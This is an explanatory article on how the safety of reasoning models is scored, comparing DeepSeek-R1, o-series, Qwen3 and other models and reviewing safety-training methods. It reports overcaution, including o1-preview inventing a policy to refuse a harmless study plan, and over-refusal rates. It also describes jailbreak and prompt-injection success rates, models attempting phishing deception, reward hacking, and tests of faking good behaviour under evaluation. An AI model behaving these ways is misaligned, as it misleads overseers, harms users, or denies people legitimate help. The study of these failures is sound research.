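# Measuring the safety of large reasoning models separately from their reasoning performance

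## What a reasoning model produces and how its safety is scored

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Early and much-studied examples are OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They do far better than ordinary chat models on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. But a high mathematics score does not show whether a model will help a user who wants to hurt someone, so researchers have to test for that separately. Most of the founding studies tested models from late 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models have since overtaken these, so the date of a result matters as much as its size.

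### The reasoning trace and the final answer

Unlike an ordinary chat model, which begins its reply at once, a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, the text of its intermediate steps. In the trace it may split a problem into parts, try and abandon approaches, and check its own work. The final answer, which is addressed to the user, follows the trace. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the whole response as y = y_CoT ⊕ y_ans, the trace joined to the answer. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, an older name for these written-out steps.

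The training of R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, shows where the trace comes from. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the developers gave a base language model questions whose answers a program could check, and sampled 16 outputs for each question. An output earned reward for a correct answer, and for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers and its answer after them. Training then made outputs that scored above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (word fragments) without anyone specifying what they should contain.

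The trace matters for safety partly because people may read it. DeepSeek-R1 displays its trace, other products show a summary, and OpenAI's o-series models hide theirs, which is why Jiang and colleagues left the o-series out of their tests. The trace also tends to determine the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that the R1 models refuse when the trace concludes that a request is unsafe and otherwise comply, whereas a chat model usually refuses in its first words. But a trace may spell out harmful detail that the final answer withholds, so Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) label the request, the trace and the answer separately in *TRACE*.

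### From a set of requests to a number

Researchers score a model's safety by choosing a set of requests, sampling the model's responses, having a judge label each response, and aggregating the labels. Choices at every step can change the score.

The simplest request sets consist of plainly harmful requests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared the usage policies of several model providers and wrote or collected the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which fall into six categories that all the providers forbid, such as violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. They kept only requests that the providers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer in writing within an hour. The second condition makes responses easy to grade and means that publishing them reveals little.

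*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is much broader. It draws 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and tests them with 5,694 requests. Some of these look harmless, such as those asking the model to decide whether a bank customer qualifies for a loan. The model fails if it decides without any caution about using the result. What counts as harmful in a test therefore depends on which regulations and policies its makers adopted.

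Adversarial requests, often called jailbreaks, are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. A group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built the WildJailbreak collection for *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). They searched logs of real conversations for tactics users had tried, then had language models rewrite direct harmful requests using several of these tactics at once. Most of the collection is training data, but the group held back 2,000 adversarial harmful requests for testing, along with 250 harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

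*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) focuses on requests of that last sort, which are harmless but sound alarming. It contains 250 of them, written by hand, in ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as when a user asks where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence inside a video game or private facts about a fictional character. Another 200 requests are unsafe versions of the harmless ones, changed as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes a question about killing a person.

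A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness; at zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Jiang and colleagues collected one response at temperature zero to each request in their full sets, and five random samples for each request in smaller sets of 60 and 50. Testers also have to decide whether to test a model alone or a service that adds filters to it. DeepSeek's own service sends suspicious conversations to a second model for review, which cut R1's share of unsafe responses on the company's in-house questions from 25.2% to 8.5%.

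The judge that labels the responses may be a person, a rule or another model. In the original XSTest study, two human annotators labelled each response. The simplest rule searches the text for stock refusal phrases. Most large studies use either a guardrail model, which is a classifier that detects unsafe prompts or outputs (Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice), or a general model such as GPT-4o given written instructions. All of these judges make mistakes, and studies differ in which text they give the judge. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) reports scores for the final answer alone, while the *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports results with and without the reasoning trace.

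Researchers choose the judge separately from the request set, so two papers can both report "StrongREJECT" scores that are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues used StrongREJECT's requests but had Llama Guard label the responses safe or unsafe, whereas StrongREJECT's own judge grades how useful a response would be to someone with a harmful aim.

Most safety scores come from counting the judge's labels. The safe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge labels safe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that draw an unsafe response. With one response to each request, it equals one minus the safe rate. If 17 of 100 requests draw unsafe responses, the safe rate is 83% and the attack success rate is 17%. Successful attacks can vary widely in what they achieve, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*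 (2026) cautions against treating unsafe text as equivalent to an agent that sends an unauthorised email.

A safe rate includes safe answers as well as refusals, so it differs from a refusal rate, although papers sometimes use one where a reader would expect the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and the first two are both safe. A response that answers a risky question with accurate warnings and no dangerous detail therefore counts toward the safe rate but not the refusal rate. AIR-Bench uses a strict refusal rate. Its judge gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for real assistance, even with a disclaimer, and the headline rate counts only the 1s.

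### Safe@1, ConsSafe@K and Safe@K

With several samples for each request there is more than one way to count. Jiang and colleagues define three metrics. Let K be the number of responses sampled for a request, and let sᵢ be 1 if the judge labels response i safe and 0 if not. Then:

Safe@1 = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

ConsSafe@K = 1 if s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K ≥ K/2, and 0 otherwise

Safe@K = 1 if every sᵢ equals 1, and 0 otherwise

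Safe@1 is the average chance that a single response is safe. ConsSafe@K is a vote, which the safe responses win if they make up at least half. Safe@K demands that all K be safe. Averaging each of these over all the requests in a set gives the percentages that papers report. Jiang and colleagues use K = 5, for which the possible results on a single request include these:

| Safe responses out of five | Safe@1 | ConsSafe@5 | Safe@5 |
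|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A request with four safe responses out of five scores 0.8 on Safe@1, 1 on the majority vote and 0 on Safe@K. Suppose that each response in a test is safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Safe@1 will be about 90%, and a majority of the five responses will be safe for about 99% of requests. But all five will be safe for only 59% of requests (0.9⁵), and with twenty responses per request, all of them will be safe for only 12%. A Safe@K value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing K.

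A model's failures may not be independent. If it always gave unsafe responses to the same tenth of requests and never to the rest, all three metrics would be 90%. The gap between Safe@1 and Safe@K therefore gives some indication of whether failures cluster on particular requests or are spread across all of them. DeepSeek-R1 fell between these two patterns on the 60 StrongREJECT requests. Its Safe@1 was 93.7% and its Safe@5 was 78.3%, while independent failures at a uniform rate would have given a Safe@5 of about 72%.

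The safety metrics are modeled on the ones developers use for reasoning. In programming tests, pass@K measures whether at least one of K attempts works, which is reasonable because a programmer can discard the failures. Someone with a harmful aim can discard refusals in the same way, by asking five times and keeping the one response that helps. A model therefore passes Safe@K only if all K attempts are safe.

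### Why a refusal rate needs a companion

A model that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have a perfect safe rate on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and AIR-Bench. Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". They also note that a model that complies with everything gets full marks on the 250 safe requests in XSTest, their own test, so they added unsafe counterparts to detect such models.

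Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A higher refusal rate is usually better on harmful requests but worse on XSTest's safe requests. XSTest's annotators separate full refusals from partial refusals, in which a model declines and then answers anyway, or answers only part of the question. Studies differ on whether they count partial refusals as refusals.

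Over-refusal and harmful compliance appear to be nearly independent. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between them across 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download), and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports −0.10 across 72 models in a very different setting. A model can do badly on both, and training can improve one while worsening the other. When the WildJailbreak group trained a model on only the harmful half of their data, it refused 54.4% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when trained on the full data.

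Some researchers combine the two rates into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats refusal as a detection task and reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were warranted) and recall (the share of harmful requests refused). A single score makes models easier to rank, but precision depends on how many harmless requests the test contains, so the two separate rates are safer to compare across studies.

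### How reasoning scores differ

Reasoning performance is easier to score than safety because the questions have right answers. DeepSeek-AI tested R1 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students; programming tasks, scored by running the code on test cases; and GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The usual measure is pass@1, the average accuracy over several sampled attempts. R1's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME was 79.8%. Safe@1 is calculated the same way, but it counts safe responses instead of correct ones.

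Safety and mathematics are scored with similar formulas, but a program can check a mathematical answer, while a safety label depends on a judgement about what a model ought to say. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make this contrast in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and add that a more capable model may deserve a worse safety rating, since it can produce dangerous material that a weak model could not.

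Training also affects the two kinds of score differently. R1's reward for correct mathematics had no safety component. A separate reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored safety. In the last reinforcement-learning stage, the preference-based rewards applied only during the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Later training can raise safety scores while lowering reasoning scores. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small R1 model on safe responses written by GPT-3.5, its safe rate on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, while its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

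Researchers disagree about how to interpret the relation between reasoning scores and safety scores. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers have made these models much better at reasoning without making them correspondingly safe. A second view is that reasoning can itself make a model safer, because a model that works through a request before answering has a chance to recognise the harm in it and apply the rules it has learned. A third view, for which Yu and colleagues supply much of the argument, is that safety scores partly measure something other than safety, so a gap or an improvement in them does not necessarily reflect a difference in actual safety.

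## The view that safety has fallen behind reasoning

Safety could fall behind reasoning because of what developers reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a developer keep training a model on mathematics and programming for as long as its accuracy improves, but nothing in the process rewards the model for refusing a request. If the model had little safety training to begin with, its safety should stay roughly the same while its reasoning improves. If it had a lot, the new training may undo some of it. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

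*DeepSeek-R1* lends this argument some support from the developer's side. Over 10,400 steps of such training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For these problems, DeepSeek-AI deliberately avoided rewards from another model, because long training against such rewards tends to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. But R1's safety reward had to come from a model, and DeepSeek-AI used such rewards only at the end of training because of this risk. The method that greatly improved R1's reasoning was therefore hard to extend to its safety. Meanwhile, spending on reinforcement learning has grown. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts it at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) and credits it for the newer model's performance.

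The modest version of this view is that learning to reason does not by itself make a model safe, which researchers can establish by finding unsafe reasoning models. The stronger version is that learning to reason makes a model less safe than it was. To establish that, researchers have to compare the same model before and after reasoning training. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) lean towards the stronger version when they list unsafe behaviour and hallucination among the unintended effects of reinforcement learning.

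### Thirteen reasoning models

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. Seven are R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models distilled from it, meaning they learned from reasoning traces that R1 wrote. Three others are also open-weight models (QwQ, Sky-T1 and Skywork-o1). The team accessed the remaining three, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Kimi k1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through their developers' services. The percentages below come from the smaller sets of 60 StrongREJECT and 50 WildJailbreak requests, with five responses sampled per request.

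| Model | StrongREJECT, Safe@1 | WildJailbreak, Safe@1 | WildJailbreak, Safe@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 24.7 | 49.6 | 36.0 |
| R1-7B | 35.3 | 48.4 | 28.0 |
| R1-8B | 47.7 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| R1-14B | 58.0 | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| R1-32B | 58.7 | 53.6 | 38.0 |
| R1-70B | 60.0 | 71.6 | 52.0 |
| R1 | 93.7 | 72.4 | 56.0 |
| Skywork-o1 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 36.0 |
| QwQ | 97.0 | 66.4 | 46.0 |
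| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 88.0 | 54.8 | 44.0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 72.7 | 47.2 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99.2 | 98.0 |

R1 handled nearly all the plainly harmful requests safely, but more than a quarter of its responses to the disguised ones were unsafe. The safety scores of QwQ and Gemini fell even more between the two sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no unsafe responses to the plain requests and only two in 250 to the disguised ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no model did well on both sets, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures for Claude. They warn that the three commercial services may filter requests or responses, which could make the underlying models look safer than they are.

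These figures come from small sets. On the full sets, at temperature zero, R1's safe rate was nine or ten points lower, at 84.7% on StrongREJECT and 62.8% on WildJailbreak. Temperature also affects safety, at least for the small models. R1-7B's Safe@K fell from 30% to under 20% as the team raised the temperature to 1.2.

Within the R1 family, safety on StrongREJECT rose with model size, from 24.7% for the smallest model to 93.7% for R1. The rise was less regular on WildJailbreak, where the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one, and on the full WildJailbreak set R1 itself fell below R1-70B. The models also differ in ways other than size. The two smallest started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, R1-70B started from a Llama chat model that already had safety training, and R1 had its own safety reward. Still, R1 was both the strongest reasoner in the family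 and the safest on plain requests, which counts against the view that better reasoning in itself makes a model less safe.

### R1, its relatives and o3-mini

In February 2025, Zhou and colleagues chose five models to compare reasoning models with the models most closely related to them. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, were built from the same base model. R1-70B was built from Llama 3.3 70B, which they also tested. The fifth model was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

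Besides AIR-Bench, the team used three cybersecurity tests: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code, and 200 simulated phishing conversations in which the tested model had instructions to deceive another model into giving up information or running malicious software. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives safe rates in per cent. For the phishing conversations, the safe rate is the share in which the tested model never attempted the deception.

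| Model | AIR-Bench | Help with cyberattacks | Misuse of a code tool | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| R1-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

R1 scored 18.5 points below o3-mini for safety on AIR-Bench and more than 70 points below it on requests for help with cyberattacks. Blanket refusal does not explain the gap, since o3-mini complied fully with 92.8% of the 250 harmless XSTest requests, only slightly less than the 94.8% to 98.0% for the other four models. R1's unsafe answers also tended to be more useful than V3's to someone with a harmful aim.

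The results for R1 and V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, are more mixed. R1 was safer on two tests. It scored 51.6% on AIR-Bench to V3's 38.8%, and jailbreaks succeeded against it in 73.9% of cases, compared with 84.6% for V3. But R1 was less safe on help with cyberattacks and much less safe with the code tool. It was also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model receives to override its task. These attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time against R1 and 34.3% against V3. Both models failed every phishing conversation. These results do not look like a general loss of safety. They also do not show how reasoning training affected V3, because R1 and V3 were trained differently from the same base model.

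### Before and after reasoning training

A better comparison is with the same model before it was trained to reason. Llama 3.3 70B and R1-70B are such a pair, and comparing them gives the stronger claim more support. R1-70B scored lower than Llama 3.3 on all four tests in the table, with the largest drop, 27 points, on misuse of the code tool. Prompt injection also succeeded against it more often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation lowered safety in every test, but this is too strong, because in their own jailbreak results attacks succeeded against R1-70B in 74.6% of cases and against Llama 3.3 in 82.1%.

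Jiang and colleagues compared the same two models more directly. They collected responses from both to the StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak requests, used their safety judge to filter the pairs down to 350, and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was safer. R1-70B won 32.3% of the comparisons, tied 22.0% and lost 45.7%. Leaving out the ties, the parent won about 59% of the time. One of the paper's captions incorrectly describes the 32.3% as the share of R1-70B's responses that were safe. The comparisons measure only relative safety, so an unsafe response can win if the other is worse, and a safe response can lose if the other is safer.

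The same team also compared R1-70B with Llama 3.1 70B, the base model that the chat model was built from, and R1-70B won 76.6% of comparisons. They suggest that R1-70B kept some of the chat model's safety training, which would mean that distillation weakened that training but did not remove it.

Models that accept images as well as text showed larger losses. In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five open multimodal reasoning models with the four base models they were built from. GPT-4o-mini rated each response for harm from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate was 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for their base models, a difference of 31.30 points. (The abstract gives 37.44% without explaining the discrepancy.) When only the final answers were judged, the gap was 25.89 points. One reasoning model, R1-Onevision,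 gave harmful help with more than half of the requests about illegal activity, while its base model did so with fewer than 3%.

Fang and colleagues call this loss a "reasoning tax". Their detailed ratings suggest that it occurred mainly on plain requests. On one of their two request sets, R1-Onevision's average harm rating for plain text requests was 3.6, against 1.5 for its base model. When the harmful request came partly in an image designed to get past safety training, R1-Onevision's rating was 4.2 and the base model's was 3.6. The base model already failed most of those requests, so there was little room for safety to get worse.

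Mulberry-Llama seemed to be an exception among the five because its attack success rate was slightly lower than its base model's, and the researchers wondered whether its design could guide safer ones. But on the same request set, its average rating improved only for plain requests, from 2.3 to 2.0, and worsened under the image attacks, from 2.5 to 3.4.

### Open-weight models in 2026

All of those models are now old. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison on newer open-weight models. It used about 1,640 harmful requests from two public collections, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

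Some of their evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models whose users can switch the reasoning trace on or off. The weights stay the same, so differences in training cannot explain a change in the score. Switching the trace on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested:

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
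| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increases were modest, and at the largest size the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0535). The increases were larger, between 5 and 13 points, when an unsafe trace also counted as a failure.

OLMo 3's developers released the model at several stages, so researchers can study the effects of training. One branch of the 7-billion-parameter model became a chat model and another a reasoning model. Both were far safer than their common base. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 3.9% for the chat model and 7.6% for the reasoning model. On AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 9.8% and 15.3%, respectively. Because the two branches differed in training data and objectives, Latif and colleagues do not attribute the difference between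 them to reasoning.

A less prominent result from the same study is more relevant to the argument about rewards. The OLMo 3 developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with a different objective for each version. The version trained on mathematics gave unsafe answers to 35.1% of SORRY-Bench requests and 39.2% of AILuminate requests, slightly better than the base model on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. This matches the stagnation expected under this view. But the unsafe rates fell to 10.3% and 13.9% for the version trained to follow instructions, and rose to 55.7% and 59.3% for a version trained on general tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore improved safety in some cases and worsened it in others, depending on the objective and the data that came with it.

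These models are small, and results for larger ones are more mixed. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a Korean open-weight model with 688 billion parameters. Its developers wrote or collected 224 adversarial prompts in Korean, most of them conversations that build up to the harmful request over several turns, and tested them on four models with reasoning off and on. GPT-5 judged whether each attack succeeded.

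| Model | Attack success rate, reasoning off | Attack success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

A.X K2 became nearly three times as easy to attack with reasoning on, a problem its developers acknowledge and are still working on. Qwen3.5 hardly changed, and GLM-5.1 became much safer. The test comes from A.X K2's developers and covers one language, but it used the same prompts and judge for all four models. The GLM-5.1 result contradicts a general rule that reasoning lowers safety.

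Other work from 2026 is similarly mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), an audit with matched baselines, found that reasoning training does not preserve a model's safety and related qualities by default. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 45.33% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for harder reasoning, and 9.60% of the time against the standard V3.2. In *DeepSight* (2026), reasoning models averaged 11.6% on a manipulation test, where higher is safer, compared with about 30% for other models. But all three reasoning models scored above 94% on a test for faking good behaviour under evaluation, and two tied for first on a deception test.

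### What a gap between developers can show

The most striking safety gaps in this literature, between R1 and o3-mini and between R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also the weakest evidence about the effect of reasoning, because all three are reasoning models. If long reasoning traces made models unsafe whatever else their developers did, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have failed as well. Both came from developers that had put a great deal of work into safety, and both may have had filters around the model. Zhou and colleagues suspect that R1 had too little safety training, and they note that the safeguards behind commercial models cannot be inspected.

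Latif and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests, with the two Claude models free to reason before answering. Two open reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to more than half. Part of the gap comes from the services rather than the models, since about a fifth of GPT-5.5's responses were blocked or empty and counted as safe. Leaving those out raises its rates only to 3.0% and 4.3%. The choice of judge makes more difference. Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small Qwen chat model with no reasoning training complied with 13.1% of harmful requests, while the three commercial models complied with 17.0% to 23.2%.

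Someone who holds the view could reply that the cause matters less than the outcome. Anyone can run an open-weight reasoning model without filters, so if such models reason well but often fail to refuse harmful requests, the public faces the same risk whether reasoning or neglected safety training is to blame. This is a fair reply and a good reason to test each model before release, but it defends only the modest claim. The cause also affects the remedy. A developer who neglected safety training can add more, but if reasoning itself made the model unsafe, fixing it might mean giving up some of the model's usefulness.

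The phrase "fallen behind" is also a problem because nobody has a scale for comparing a gain of 62 points on a mathematics competition with a safe rate of 72% on jailbreaks. To compare the pace of progress, researchers would need safety scores for one developer's successive models as well. The studies from early 2025 cover many developers' models at a single point in time, and in the one model family where they show a trend, the larger models were mostly safer.

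Attempts to repair reasoning models' safety offer some evidence on whether neglect is the better explanation. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found the safety of four reasoning models unsatisfactory, then reduced their rates of harmful responses to near zero on two standard sets of harmful requests. Latif and colleagues had a smaller success with VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model from 2026. Training on just 30 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, cut its rate of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, while its score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied both the rewards in training and the labels in the test, so VibeThinker may partly have learned to produce responses that Claude labels safe. Even so, if training on so few prompts can remove about a third of the unsafe responses with almost no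 loss in mathematics, at least some of the shortfall came from a lack of safety training.

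## The view that reasoning can make models safer

If a lack of safety training explains much of the safety shortfall in reasoning models, developers can add that training, and a reasoning model may benefit more from it than a chat model would. A reasoning model can recall the rule that applies, work out what the request is for, and correct its mistakes before it answers. But this view depends on developers training their models to reason about safety, not only about mathematics.

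### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI made this case in December 2024, when it described how it had trained its o-series models. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company traced the safety failures of chat models to two causes. Chat models have to answer at once, however difficult the request. They also never see the rules they are supposed to follow, and have to infer them from large sets of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the rules and then trains it to reason from them, in four steps:

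1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model prompts on sensitive subjects, adds the safety rules for each subject, and collects the model's traces and answers. Because the rules are in the prompt, the traces refer to them.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor responses. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them.
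4. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring responses against the rules.

Older methods also start from written rules, but use them only to label or rank answers, and the model learns from the labels. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) also argue that safety training that relies on human labels will be hard to keep up as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to judge their answers. Deliberative alignment doesn't need human-written reasoning traces or answers.

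OpenAI's main example is a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, with instructions not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the message, finds that the user wants to hide payments from the police, notes that the cipher is an attempt to trick it, checks the policy and refuses. The example shows why reasoning ability might help safety directly, since a model unable to decode the message could not have refused for the right reason.

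OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's leading chat model at the time. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests, safe responses | 99 | 100 |
| Harder harmful requests, safe responses | 71.3 | 92 |
| Toxic conversations from real users, safe responses | 94.5 | 98 |
| Standard harmless requests, answered | 91 | 93 |
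| Harmless XSTest requests, answered | 92.4 | 94 |
| Harmful requests with images, safe responses | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests with images, answered | 48 | 96 |

On text, o1 was safer and refused fewer harmless requests, so its safety gains did not come from refusing more. The largest gain was 21 points, on the harder harmful requests. With images, o1 gave slightly more unsafe responses but stopped refusing about half of the harmless requests. OpenAI also reported large gains in resisting jailbreaks, including on a strict version of StrongREJECT that counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each request.

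These results show that a reasoning model can be safer than a strong chat model from the same developer, but not how much of the gain came from reasoning, because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, including their safety training. OpenAI wrote the rules, most of the tests and the instructions for the automated judge, so the scores mainly measure how closely o1 follows OpenAI's policy. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for this purpose, but noted that the jailbreaks in the tests were designed to beat models trained without it. He was more worried about relying on it as a main strategy. A model that reasons carefully from written rules will do well only if the rules are right and it has no aims that conflict with them.

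Reasoning about rules can also introduce a new kind of error, in which the model invents a rule and follows it. OpenAI used a monitor to search 102,443 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version, for signs of deception. It flagged only 180, but in 91 of these the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. When one user asked for a study plan for a university application, the model reasoned that writing one would be academic cheating and refused.

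Guan and colleagues saw o1 as a reason for optimism that safety was advancing along with capability, though they warned that this "may not persist indefinitely". Later evidence from other developers is partly favourable. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. The researchers credit built-in reasoning and self-reflection. But this again compares models from different developers, and the same study found that distillation and other late stages of training may weaken safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models, which would limit how much teaching them safety rules can achieve.

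### Training on safe reasoning

OpenAI published neither its training data nor its full training code, so outside researchers built their own sets of safe reasoning traces. Jiang and colleagues made the first, also called SafeChain. They took 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and had R1-70B write five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard labelled all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples and cost about $200.

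For comparison, they made a second set with the same prompts and safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that writes no reasoning trace. They fine-tuned R1-7B on each:

| Test (per cent) | R1-7B | Trained on SafeChain | Trained on GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe rate | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 |
| WildJailbreak, safe rate | 49.6 | 61.2 | 96.8 |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 3.2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
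| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 |
| HumanEval (simpler programming) | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 |

Training on SafeChain mostly preserved the model's mathematical ability, with a drop on the AIME of two problems out of 30. But nearly half of the model's responses to StrongREJECT were still unsafe, which is a poor result for a safety method. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers made the model much safer but greatly lowered its LiveCodeBench score. That loss did not extend to all programming, since HumanEval scores rose by more than 20 points with either training set.

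In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025; conference version July 2026), Zhang, Loye and colleagues found a reason why training on safe traces from R1 improves safety so little. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses, and kept those that a guardrail model judged safe in both trace and answer. Training R1-7B on 1,000 of these, plus 100 harmless examples, reduced the success rate of their strongest attack only from 66% to 54%.

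They found five risky patterns in the traces. In some traces, the model never recognised that the request was harmful. In others, it debated whether to fulfil the request, supplied harmful details while reasoning, or reached a conclusion that its answer then contradicted. In the fifth pattern, which they call weak vacillation, the model rejected the harmful request but hesitated over how it was framed, such as whether to play the character that the jailbreak called for. The guardrail model removed most examples of the other patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66% because such traces contain nothing harmful. In a test with 250 examples per condition, removing only the other four patterns did not help, but removing weak vacillation as well reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

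Filtering out every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead told R1 to look for risks first, refuse immediately if it found any, and not consider other ways of fulfilling the request. They also tried short traces from GPT-4o, a template that checks the request against eight categories of harm, and a fixed refusal with no trace. The table averages their results over four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Attack success is measured on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and with two kinds of jailbreak. Reasoning is measured on two mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench.

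| Training data | Attack success rate | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 64.8% | 2.0% |
| R1's ordinary safe traces | 40.8% | 64.0% | 1.9% |
| R1's traces with improved instructions | 5.7% | 62.7% | 7.5% |
| Short traces | 6.8% | 63.7% | 6.9% |
| Template traces | 4.2% | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| Refusals with no trace | 31.5% | 56.0% | 4.8% |

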